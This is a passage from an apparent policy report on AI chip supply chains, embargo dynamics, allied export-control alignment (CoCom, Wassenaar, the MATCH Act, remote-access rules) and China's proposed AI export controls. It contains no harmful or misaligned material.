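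6. Data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google alone had about 25%, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Anyone with enough chips and electricity can copy this step fairly quickly. One American site, Colossus 1, doubled its capacity in under six months, as Epoch AI records.
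7. Rental. Cloud companies sell time on their chips to customers almost anywhere. A customer can change provider much faster than a chip designer can change factory, provided that another provider has capacity to spare.

### Why trade totals miss the dependence

Trade statistics measure goods by price, which is a poor guide to how hard they are to replace. Suppose a country imports $10 billion of clothes from twenty countries and $1 billion of lithography machines from one. The clothes count for ten times as much in the statistics. But shops can replace a clothing supplier that stops selling by paying a little more elsewhere, whereas if the machine supplier stops, the country cannot build its next chip factory at any price.

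The Federal Reserve (2026) tracks the world's AI-related imports monthly. Such data can show a boom in servers, but not that most of the servers depend on the same factories in Taiwan.

Trade figures can also be wrong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI reads the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

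A better way to measure dependence is to follow the chips into the products that contain them. If a Chinese factory buys a German machine with a Taiwanese chip inside, customs records it as German machinery, but a shortage in Taiwan would still stop the sale. Epoch traced such links through input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the United States.

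That makes the dependence lopsided, though other countries also depend on China for some parts and materials. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) notes that electronics sold around the world contain Chinese circuit boards, and warns that the United States may soon depend on China for older kinds of chips as well. China also has a chokepoint in rare earths.

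American chip companies need Chinese customers too. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, models a full break with China in which these companies lose all their Chinese revenue and foreign competitors can take over the sales. It assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop those competitors. The rule lets Washington restrict exports from other countries, a power governments rarely have in ordinary trade.

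### Why a chip embargo works slowly

Oil is a flow, because a country burns it and has to buy more. Suppose a country uses a million barrels a day, imports 600,000 of them and has 90 million in reserve. If imports stop, the reserve fills the gap for 150 days. After that, the country loses 60% of its supply, and many cars and factories stop. Grain is similar, except that farmers can plant more for the next harvest.

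Chips are a stock, so every chip a country owns still works the day after an embargo. The country's share of the world's chips then shrinks.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has chips equal to about 1.8 million of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model that analysts use as a common unit. Chinese companies made about half of this capacity, and legal imports and smuggling supplied roughly a quarter each. The world total in that comparison is 20 million, so China's share is 9%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the world's stock will grow at about the same rate, and a country that gets no new chips will have a share of

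**starting share ÷ 2.5ᵗ**

after t years. The table below applies this to China, on the deliberately unrealistic assumption that it also stops making and smuggling chips.

| Years after the cut | World stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | China's stock (millions) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 50 | 1.8 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 125 | 1.8 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 312.5 | 1.8 | 0.6% |

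Fast growth makes an embargo very damaging but also easy to undo. If sales resumed after two years and China bought 9% of the third year's new chips, its share would be back to 6% by the end of that year. An embargo therefore needs unusually steady political support, because one year of sales can cancel most of the effect of a two-year ban.

A country under embargo can also become more capable even as its share of the world's computing power shrinks. Its old chips could still train new models, and better training methods would get more out of them each year. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can still train competitive models by concentrating its chips on a few priority projects. The tradeoff is that fewer companies can work at the frontier, and they can train fewer models at once and offer them to users only on a smaller scale. An embargo is therefore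 a reasonable way to stay ahead of a rival, but a poor way to permanently keep it from gaining a dangerous ability.

The chips a country already has when an embargo begins fall behind newer ones. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years, while their power use doubles only about every 15 years. At those rates, the best chip on sale three years into an embargo is about 4.3 times as fast as the best one available when it began, while drawing about 15% more power. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, contrasts this ageing with the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s telecoms boom, which carried internet traffic long after many of the companies that laid them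 had failed.

Unlike oil buyers, chip buyers still need the supplier after delivery, because chips break and their software needs updates. ChinaTalk questions how well smuggled chips work in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them, though other engineers may be able to. Servicing matters even more for lithography machines, which is one reason it has become part of the dispute over ASML.

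### Computing that crosses borders when chips stay put

Chinese companies also rent computing abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Including this rented compute raises China's share of the world total from 9% to 14%. Estimates of national shares therefore depend a good deal on whether they count chips by location or by user. Epoch counts by location and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

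Computing capacity that Chinese users rent abroad does not appear in China's import figures. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after Washington restricted sales to China. Customs officers could record a chip's arrival in Malaysia, but nobody declared the computing it then provided to users in China. American law did not clearly cover that computing either. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

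Rented computing is more like oil than like chips, because the customer loses it on the day the provider closes the account. If every foreign provider cut off its Chinese customers at once, China would lose more than a third of the compute it uses. Renting computing to Chinese companies therefore gives the United States more leverage over them than selling them the same chips would, although Washington treats rental as a loophole.

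A rule on rental can't count shipments, so it has to count capacity. The American rule of November 2026 applies when a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Federal Register (2025) contains the legal formula for total processing performance:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, the basic step in running an AI model. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips can often handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without this term a manufacturer could double a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest score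 counts.

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion of these steps per second on 8-bit numbers:

- 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000 TPP for one chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026) gives the same figure, from TechCrunch. It takes only 222 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, at about 54,000 TPP each, to reach the threshold.

A cluster of 750 H100s is small by frontier standards, but DeepSeek could have used one to repeat the main training run of its V3 model in about 155 days. ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute Chinese companies rent abroad is nearly 1,400 times the threshold.

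The control also applies to chips that left the United States long ago, whereas a tariff applies only when a good crosses the border. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre may need new authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts using them for Chinese customers.

### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman challenged the expectation of many liberal economists and political scientists that trade would restrain governments because both sides lose when it stops. They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub, and officials able to use it, gains two powers over everyone who depends on that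 hub.

A state that controls a hub in a network can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

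In AI, the US government has used the first power much more than the second, and not always precisely. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

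The second power is mostly unused, as far as anyone outside government can tell. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing went to companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. It thinks the government should require them to report this figure. The November rule will take a first step by requiring exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers.

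A safety regime would need much the same information as export controls. Ansari says compute is appealing to regulate because inspectors can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and regulators can measure it. Being able to detect and measure compute would help an international inspector as much as an American intelligence agency, so China has good reason to be wary of both.

SWIFT is an imperfect model for chips because it is one company, while the compute supply chain has hubs in several countries. American law applies to ASML and TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, but ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands and TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan. If either government objected, it could make American orders much harder to enforce.

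Military value explains why a government would use such powers against a paying customer. A chip that runs a chatbot can also help an army choose targets. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the American controls since 2022 as an effort to limit China's compute for military and civilian purposes. In Grieco's terms, k is high for chips and close to zero for clothes, so Washington may refuse a chip sale that would profit both sides.

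### Whether the chokepoints will last

The usual objection, which Belfield concedes, is that a country cut off from chips will build its own supply. Huawei's revenue from AI processors grew from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, by the technology analysis firm Futurum. Futurum expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI chips by 2027 or 2028, and for the most advanced memory by 2028.

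Production figures suggest that a forecast of parity is optimistic. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. In the embargo example, Huawei's output would leave China with 5.4% of world compute after one year instead of 3.6%, still down from 9%.

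Some of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Epoch thinks about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China made for it that year, it would reach only about 11%. By then the main constraint will be shifting from memory to the speed of each chip. Huawei plans to compensate for its weaker factories by stacking processor circuits, but the first AI chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

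The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result from more generous assumptions about production. It assumes that Huawei will double its output to four million chips in 2027, but still projects that Huawei's computing power will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2%.

Futurum and Epoch disagree partly about what counts as escape. Futurum asks when China could manage without foreign suppliers, while Epoch asks whether Huawei can match Nvidia. China could become self-sufficient even if Huawei's chips remain behind Nvidia's. Which matters more depends on what Beijing wants. A few million slower chips may be enough to run its economy and arm its forces, but they won't be enough to keep up with American laboratories.

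It is also unclear how much of this growth the controls caused. Perry World House argues that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, buying American chips while it built its own industry. The long history of Chinese industrial policy supports that. But Chinese chipmakers gain when foreign competitors can't sell in China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) identifies the protected home market as one of China's two great structural advantages, because steady demand lets companies cut costs and pay for research. The controls probably strengthened an effort already under way, while denying it the machines it most needed.

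The US government can weaken the chokepoint much faster than Chinese engineers can. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips that fall below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP) and meet a limit on memory speed (Federal Register, 2026). The H200, at about 16,000, qualifies, while the B300 does not. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this kind of change could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

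### What this means for a common regime

Concentrated supply makes a compute regime easier to enforce than most international agreements, and supplier countries can already use TPP to write the same threshold into their laws. The growth figures also support Belfield's claim that no country could escape his Secure Chips Agreement for long by stockpiling. Ordinary trade agreements lack this leverage because a country expelled from an agreement on wheat can usually buy wheat from someone else.

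Rented computing might be a better reward for compliance than chips, because suppliers could cut it off the day a member refused an inspection. But members would know this, and countries such as China and India have little reason to run their hospitals and ministries on computing that the United States could switch off. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models has made the fear of being cut off concrete. Guarantees of access from several supplier countries might help, but only if the United States gave up the right to override them.

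The chokepoints can therefore help hold China back and help a future safety agency win members, but these two uses interfere with each other. Each time Washington uses the chokepoints against China, it gives other countries another reason to find suppliers outside its reach, and the agency would then have less to offer them. Current production figures suggest that this loss will be slow and that the suppliers will keep most of their leverage until at least 2030. But on the timetable that Ansari cites, the hardware needed to verify a treaty will not be in wide use by then, so a regime may have both the leverage and the hardware only briefly, or never.

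For now the supply chain favours a bloc, because the stages with the fewest suppliers are in the United States and countries friendly to it. Rhodium Group recommends that these countries build a market without China in key technologies, arguing that only a coalition can match Chinese scale. The United States cannot form that coalition by itself, because the home governments of ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers have their own views about selling to China.

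## How allies' export controls are brought into line

From 1949 to 1994, the United States aligned its allies' export controls through a committee in Paris, which kept common lists of goods that Western countries agreed not to sell freely to the Soviet bloc. The United States now wants common limits on chipmaking machines, but no such committee exists to adopt them. The United States has mostly written its own rules and then pressed other governments to match them.

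### What changed when Russia joined

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the controls through its own laws. Its strength came from a rule that a member needed every other member's consent to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. The United States could therefore block a French sale without claiming that American law applied in France.

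The members' agreement always depended partly on American pressure. Under a 1951 American law, countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Congress responded by banning Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years.

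The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, and Russia was a founding member. Its members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, but each government decides for itself which sales to allow. If one government refuses to license a sensitive item, it tells the others. If another government approves essentially the same sale within three years, it should report that too, but the other members can't block the sale.

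Admitting Russia brought one of the world's largest arms exporters into a regular exchange of information about weapons sales. In return, members gave up their veto over each other's exports and any agreement on which countries the controls targeted. Because decisions required consensus, Russia also had a say over which new technologies went on the lists. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members found it hard to add anything important. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and several European countries bypassed the consensus requirement by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology.

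The Wassenaar Arrangement still has 42 members, and many governments base their own control lists on it. China is not a member. A similar body could include China in talks about AI hardware, but it could not restrict exports to China the way CoCom restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, because China would not agree to a list designed to hold it back.

### American moves and allied responses

The controls on chips and chipmaking tools grew through a series of exchanges between Washington, The Hague and Tokyo.

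| American move | Allied response |
|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on advanced chips, on the tools to make them, and on American engineers who help advanced Chinese factories | July 2023: Japan requires licences for 23 types of tool. September 2023: the Netherlands requires them for ASML's newer immersion machines |
| October 2023: the United States claims control over two older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories | September 2024: the Netherlands requires its own licences for both models |
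| December 2024: the foreign direct product rule covers more foreign-made tools, with an exemption for Japan and the Netherlands | April 2025: the Netherlands adds some measuring and inspection tools |

Immersion machines print circuits by shining deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. They are a generation behind ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the company has never shipped to China. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with immersion machines by printing each layer in several passes.

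The exchange over the two older ASML machines shows why an ally might tighten its rules even when it would rather not. After Washington claimed the right to license those machines, ASML had to apply to American officials. The Dutch government took back the decision by requiring its own licences. The exemption of December 2024 gave allies a similar incentive, since a country with adequate controls of its own could stay outside the new American rule.

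The allies' rules still differ from the American ones on servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service machines in Chinese factories even if they could no longer sell those machines there. American rules forbid toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from doing this in factories that make advanced chips. Servicing can bring in as much as 25% of a toolmaker's income, so the American companies can object to the difference on commercial as well as security grounds.

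### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set terms for every country at once with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, eighteen close allies had preferential access to American AI chips, countries under arms embargoes faced a near-total ban, and all others had a cap on the computing power they could import. The cap was roughly 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, and a government could double it by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

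This was probably the closest the United States has come to offering chips as a reward for alignment, which is also how Belfield's proposed agreement would work. But Washington chose the tiers alone, and allies in the middle tier objected. The rule put ten EU members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle, so Poland, a NATO member, faced a cap that Germany did not, even though goods move freely within the EU.

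In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed it only in November 2026. So nobody knows whether the offer of a higher cap would have persuaded many governments to change their own controls.

### How the MATCH Act would work

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a more forceful plan, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*. It would give allies a deadline to copy American limits on chipmaking tools, after which the United States would impose the limits on their companies itself. The dates below follow the bill as introduced (U.S. Senate, 2026) and assume that the president signs it on 31 December 2026.

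| Days after signing | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 December 2026 | The Commerce and State Departments start negotiating with each country that makes the tools |
| 60 | 1 March 2027 | They send Congress a list of the tools and Chinese factories that the controls cover |
| 90 | 31 March | They tell Congress how the talks are going and what incentives could help |
| 150 | 30 May | They certify, country by country, whether each ally has matched the American limits |
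| 240 | 28 August | Last possible date for that certificate, if they use their one extension |

The list would cover tools that China cannot make in sufficient quality and quantity. The Senate text sets the quantity threshold at 75% of Chinese demand. If Chinese factories wanted 100 etching machines a year, the controls would generally apply if Chinese toolmakers could supply 60 good ones, but generally not if they could supply 80. All immersion lithography machines are on the list by name.

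An ally would need a policy of refusing licences for these tools anywhere in China, rather than only requiring them, with an exception for existing factories that foreign companies own and run. It would also have to stop its companies from supplying or servicing any factory on the list. The Netherlands already requires licences for many immersion machines, so the main change would be that Dutch officials could no longer grant them.

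If an ally did not match the limits, Commerce could claim jurisdiction over the finished machine or restrict essential parts. It could claim the machine because the bill covers foreign products with any American content, instead of applying the usual 25% threshold. As for parts, ASML gets the light sources for its immersion machines from Cymer, a company it owns in California, so the United States could withhold them from any machine bound for China.

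The bill also includes a limited kind of mutual recognition. The Commerce Department could lift its controls on an ally's exports once the ally adopted controls with the same practical effect, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own. Washington alone would judge whether the effect was the same.

The House and Senate versions, as introduced, differ in ways that could matter, though ChinaTalk considers them identical in substance. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the American controls take effect automatically for any ally that has not matched them. Under the Senate version, officials must first certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch government might find it hard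 to certify that. Only the House version expires, after five years.

Even a willing ally could miss the bill's deadline, which is at most 240 days. Japan's controls came into force 289 days after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch controls took 329 days, even though both allies largely accepted the American case.

### Where the bill stood in early December

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By 11 November the Senate's version of the defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The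 Trump administration had given technical advice on the text but had not endorsed it.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to keep the MATCH Act in the final package. The Act was then likely to become law, but Congress had not yet published the package or voted on it.

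Negotiators had also softened the part on servicing, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright. The value of this concession depends on how many licences Commerce would grant. It could also weaken the bill considerably, because Chinese chipmakers already have many of the machines they need. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough immersion machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would have little effect on them in that time, but IO+ expects that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months.

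ChinaTalk is less sure that a servicing ban would work. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could keep fixing the same machines for a new employer. Spare parts would be harder to get. An immersion machine regularly needs new laser components, and it is unclear whether outside suppliers such as Japan's Gigaphoton could still deliver them. The Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply some of them.

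### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government accepts that some machines should not go to China, but it objects mainly to another country making that decision. In November 2026 the foreign ministry called the US bill's reach into Dutch exports "unacceptable" and said it preferred to judge licences case by case. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the restrictions went much too far and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that the government was working to stop the bill from passing.

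ASML also has revenue at stake. China accounted for 29.1% of its net sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and the company expects about 20% in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). IO+ gives 33% for 2025, probably for machine sales alone. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14–15%, IO+ reports. That seems high for servicing alone, so the estimate may include lost sales of machines that customers would not buy without it.

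Dassen and the Dutch government also argue that the bill would defeat its own purpose by pushing China to develop competing machines faster. Members of the Dutch parliament made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The argument may be right for etching tools, where Chinese companies are already close to the leaders. It is weaker for lithography, because China already has strong reasons to develop its own machines quickly.

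Supporters of the bill can point out that American companies have been under these restrictions since 2022, while Dutch and Japanese companies earned money from the same Chinese factories. But the United States has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which makes it harder to ask the Dutch to give up sales of older machines. Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would partly address this difficulty by blocking sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

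The December concession on servicing did not change the Dutch position. Sjoerdsma still wanted to stop the bill and would consider ways to resist it if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. VietnamPlus' *Châu Âu lo ngại tác động từ dự luật của Mỹ* reports that Rob Jetten, the prime minister, called the bill unnecessary on 4 December and promised to send Congress his own letter.

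The European Commission has been more cautious. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said publicly that allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them, but he reportedly asked EU ministers in private to keep quiet to avoid annoying Washington. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* also reports that White House officials told the Europeans the bill was Congress's idea. Its chief sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, said he would not amend it to protect European industry.

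### Rules that bind foreign data centres

The United States made its rule of 16 November 2026 on remote access to chips without waiting for allied governments. The rule's limit of about 750 H100s for customers from China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Exporters who know that their chips will go to such a data centre must comply, and so must anyone who holds the chips afterwards. WilmerHale explains that this includes an operator that had no part in importing them.

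The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because Washington thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up with Chinese users. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this second requirement if their suppliers submit monthly reports. Officials will decide on the other applications partly by considering how well the importing country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). A government that wants chips for its local companies therefore has a reason to tighten its controls, even though no treaty requires it to.

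Suppose a Brazilian company legally bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 and rents 800 of them to a Chinese AI developer. It has broken no Brazilian law, but it now needs an American licence to keep this customer. Existing data centres in its position have 90 days from the date the rule took effect, so the deadline is 17 February 2027 if the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, as planned. If the company rented the chips to a Brazilian bank instead, it could keep running them without a licence. It would need a licence to import more chips, although an American cloud company in São Paulo would not.

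Data centres are exempt if they provide Chinese companies with computing only for recommendation systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. This might suit a Chinese retailer with customers in Malaysia, but not a developer that wants to train a language model.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests the bureau doubted it already had that power. Congress never passed the bill. The rule also doesn't define "significant" computing power in the passage that sets the 90-day deadline, although officials probably mean the general threshold.

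### When allies lost access to a model

Allied governments have even less influence over the most advanced American models, because the United States can withhold these models without their help. The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models covered even the company's own foreign employees. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards.

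The order made no exception for allies at first. It treated a hospital in London the same as a company in Shanghai. Even the Diffusion Rule had favoured eighteen friendly countries. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order for Mythos, the more specialised model. Commerce ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and foreign customers regained access to Fable the next day, with tighter safeguards.

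Woodward and Rogoyski report that lawyers saw this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than to chips or model weights. CoCom controlled machines and blueprints, which an ally kept once it had bought them, but an ally can lose access overnight to a model that runs on American servers. The French president warned that European governments could not build on such models.

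The order was short and may have had a good reason. But it gave allied governments no chance to align their policies with Washington's, because officials published no criteria for them to meet.

### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Allies can instead cooperate voluntarily through Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, and Reuters reports that Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of membership during the same Washington trip in which he complained about "cooperation by force". Japan and South Korea are also members. Taiwan has endorsed the group without signing, and the EU expects to join later.

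On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands was not among them. The text, which Tulsa Today published in full, defines two things that the signatories want to protect:

- Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need and that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or too much economic leverage, if it acquired them. The definition includes the means of producing them, so it is broad enough to cover ASML's machines.
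- Critical infrastructure includes the ports, power supplies, communications networks and digital platforms that those supply chains depend on.

The signatories call the protection of both a "shared endeavor" and promise to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, secure logistics hubs, and security.

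The declaration does not oblige any government to refuse an export. It has no list of controlled goods, deadline, inspections or penalties, and it does not mention China. It supports cooperation in enforcing the members' "respective policies", so each government can keep the policy it has. The signatories also did not agree on a name for the technology. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence for some of them.

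A common definition could still be useful. CoCom also depended on agreement about which goods mattered, and a working group could turn the declaration's broad categories into a list. But signing did not obviously protect Singapore. A day later, the American rule on remote access made it one of the five countries whose chip imports need special licences.

### Agreement, compliance or escape

Dependence on American technology has produced all three results, depending largely on how quickly the dependent country or company could find a substitute.

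The Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023 to 2025 come closest to agreement. Both governments shared some of Washington's worry about Chinese military technology, and both kept the right to decide on individual licences. American pressure helped, especially the threat to require US licences for Dutch machines, but CoCom's members had been under pressure too. The resulting national rules were similar but had gaps between them. The MATCH Act would close most of those gaps but would remove the discretion that had made the rules acceptable.

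If the bill passes, companies will most likely comply even if their governments still object. ASML expects to earn about a fifth of its revenue in China this year. If it defied an American order, it could lose the American parts it needs to build machines for all its customers, which would put the other four-fifths at risk too. ASML would therefore probably follow the controls even if the Dutch government refused to adopt them. China could then punish the company under Chinese rules against obeying foreign sanctions. The Emirati government has already accepted a similar bargain, agreeing to American export conditions and to limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for American chips for a very large data centre campus.

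It is easiest to stop relying on American models, since a company can switch to a Chinese one in days, as the American start-up Lindy did in June. Replacing hardware takes much longer. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that risk was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo took about fifteen years to go from political approval to its first services.

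Satellites offer a closer parallel to ASML. After Congress put commercial satellites under arms export rules in 1998, foreign manufacturers developed "ITAR-free" satellites without the American parts the rules covered. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a former congressman's argument against attaching the chip bills to the defence bill, uses this as a warning. ASML would find it harder to do the same, because the MATCH Act would cover any machine with even a trace of American content or with chips presumably made using American technology, which includes almost all advanced chips.

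American pressure can therefore probably keep allied companies complying with controls on chipmaking machines for at least the rest of the decade. It is less likely to produce a regime that allied governments would trust to treat them fairly, or would defend if the United States lost interest. The first test may come in the spring of 2027, when the Dutch and Japanese governments might have to choose between writing the controls themselves and letting the US Commerce Department write them.

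## Whether the United States and China are moving towards common rules

The United States presses its allies to adopt export controls aimed mainly at China. In October 2026, China proposed its own controls on AI, which resemble the American ones in places and include one of the same numbers. The two governments have also begun to talk about the risks of AI. These talks are better evidence of movement towards common rules than the resemblance is, but they have produced few written commitments.

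### What China proposes to control

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the 23.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes what the bans would cover:

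- AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- powerful AI agents used in those same settings
- models that developers trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese law, and then offered as a service
- some systems for checking whether media are authentic, where they help manage the risks of sending Chinese data abroad

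The licence requirements cover tools for finding software flaws, advanced agents, some chip designs, methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation software for China's minority languages. They also cover the core technology of frontier models, including weights, source code and architecture. A developer would need a licence to export these if the model met any one of three tests:

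1. Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which is roughly the number of weights in the model.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The first test would not yet cover any released Chinese model. ChinaTalk (2026) found that none had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters.

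Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token (a word or part of a word), so a very large model can take relatively little computation to train. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. A model that has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 95 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion operations, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵. That is only a sixth of the first threshold, although the model is well over the second.

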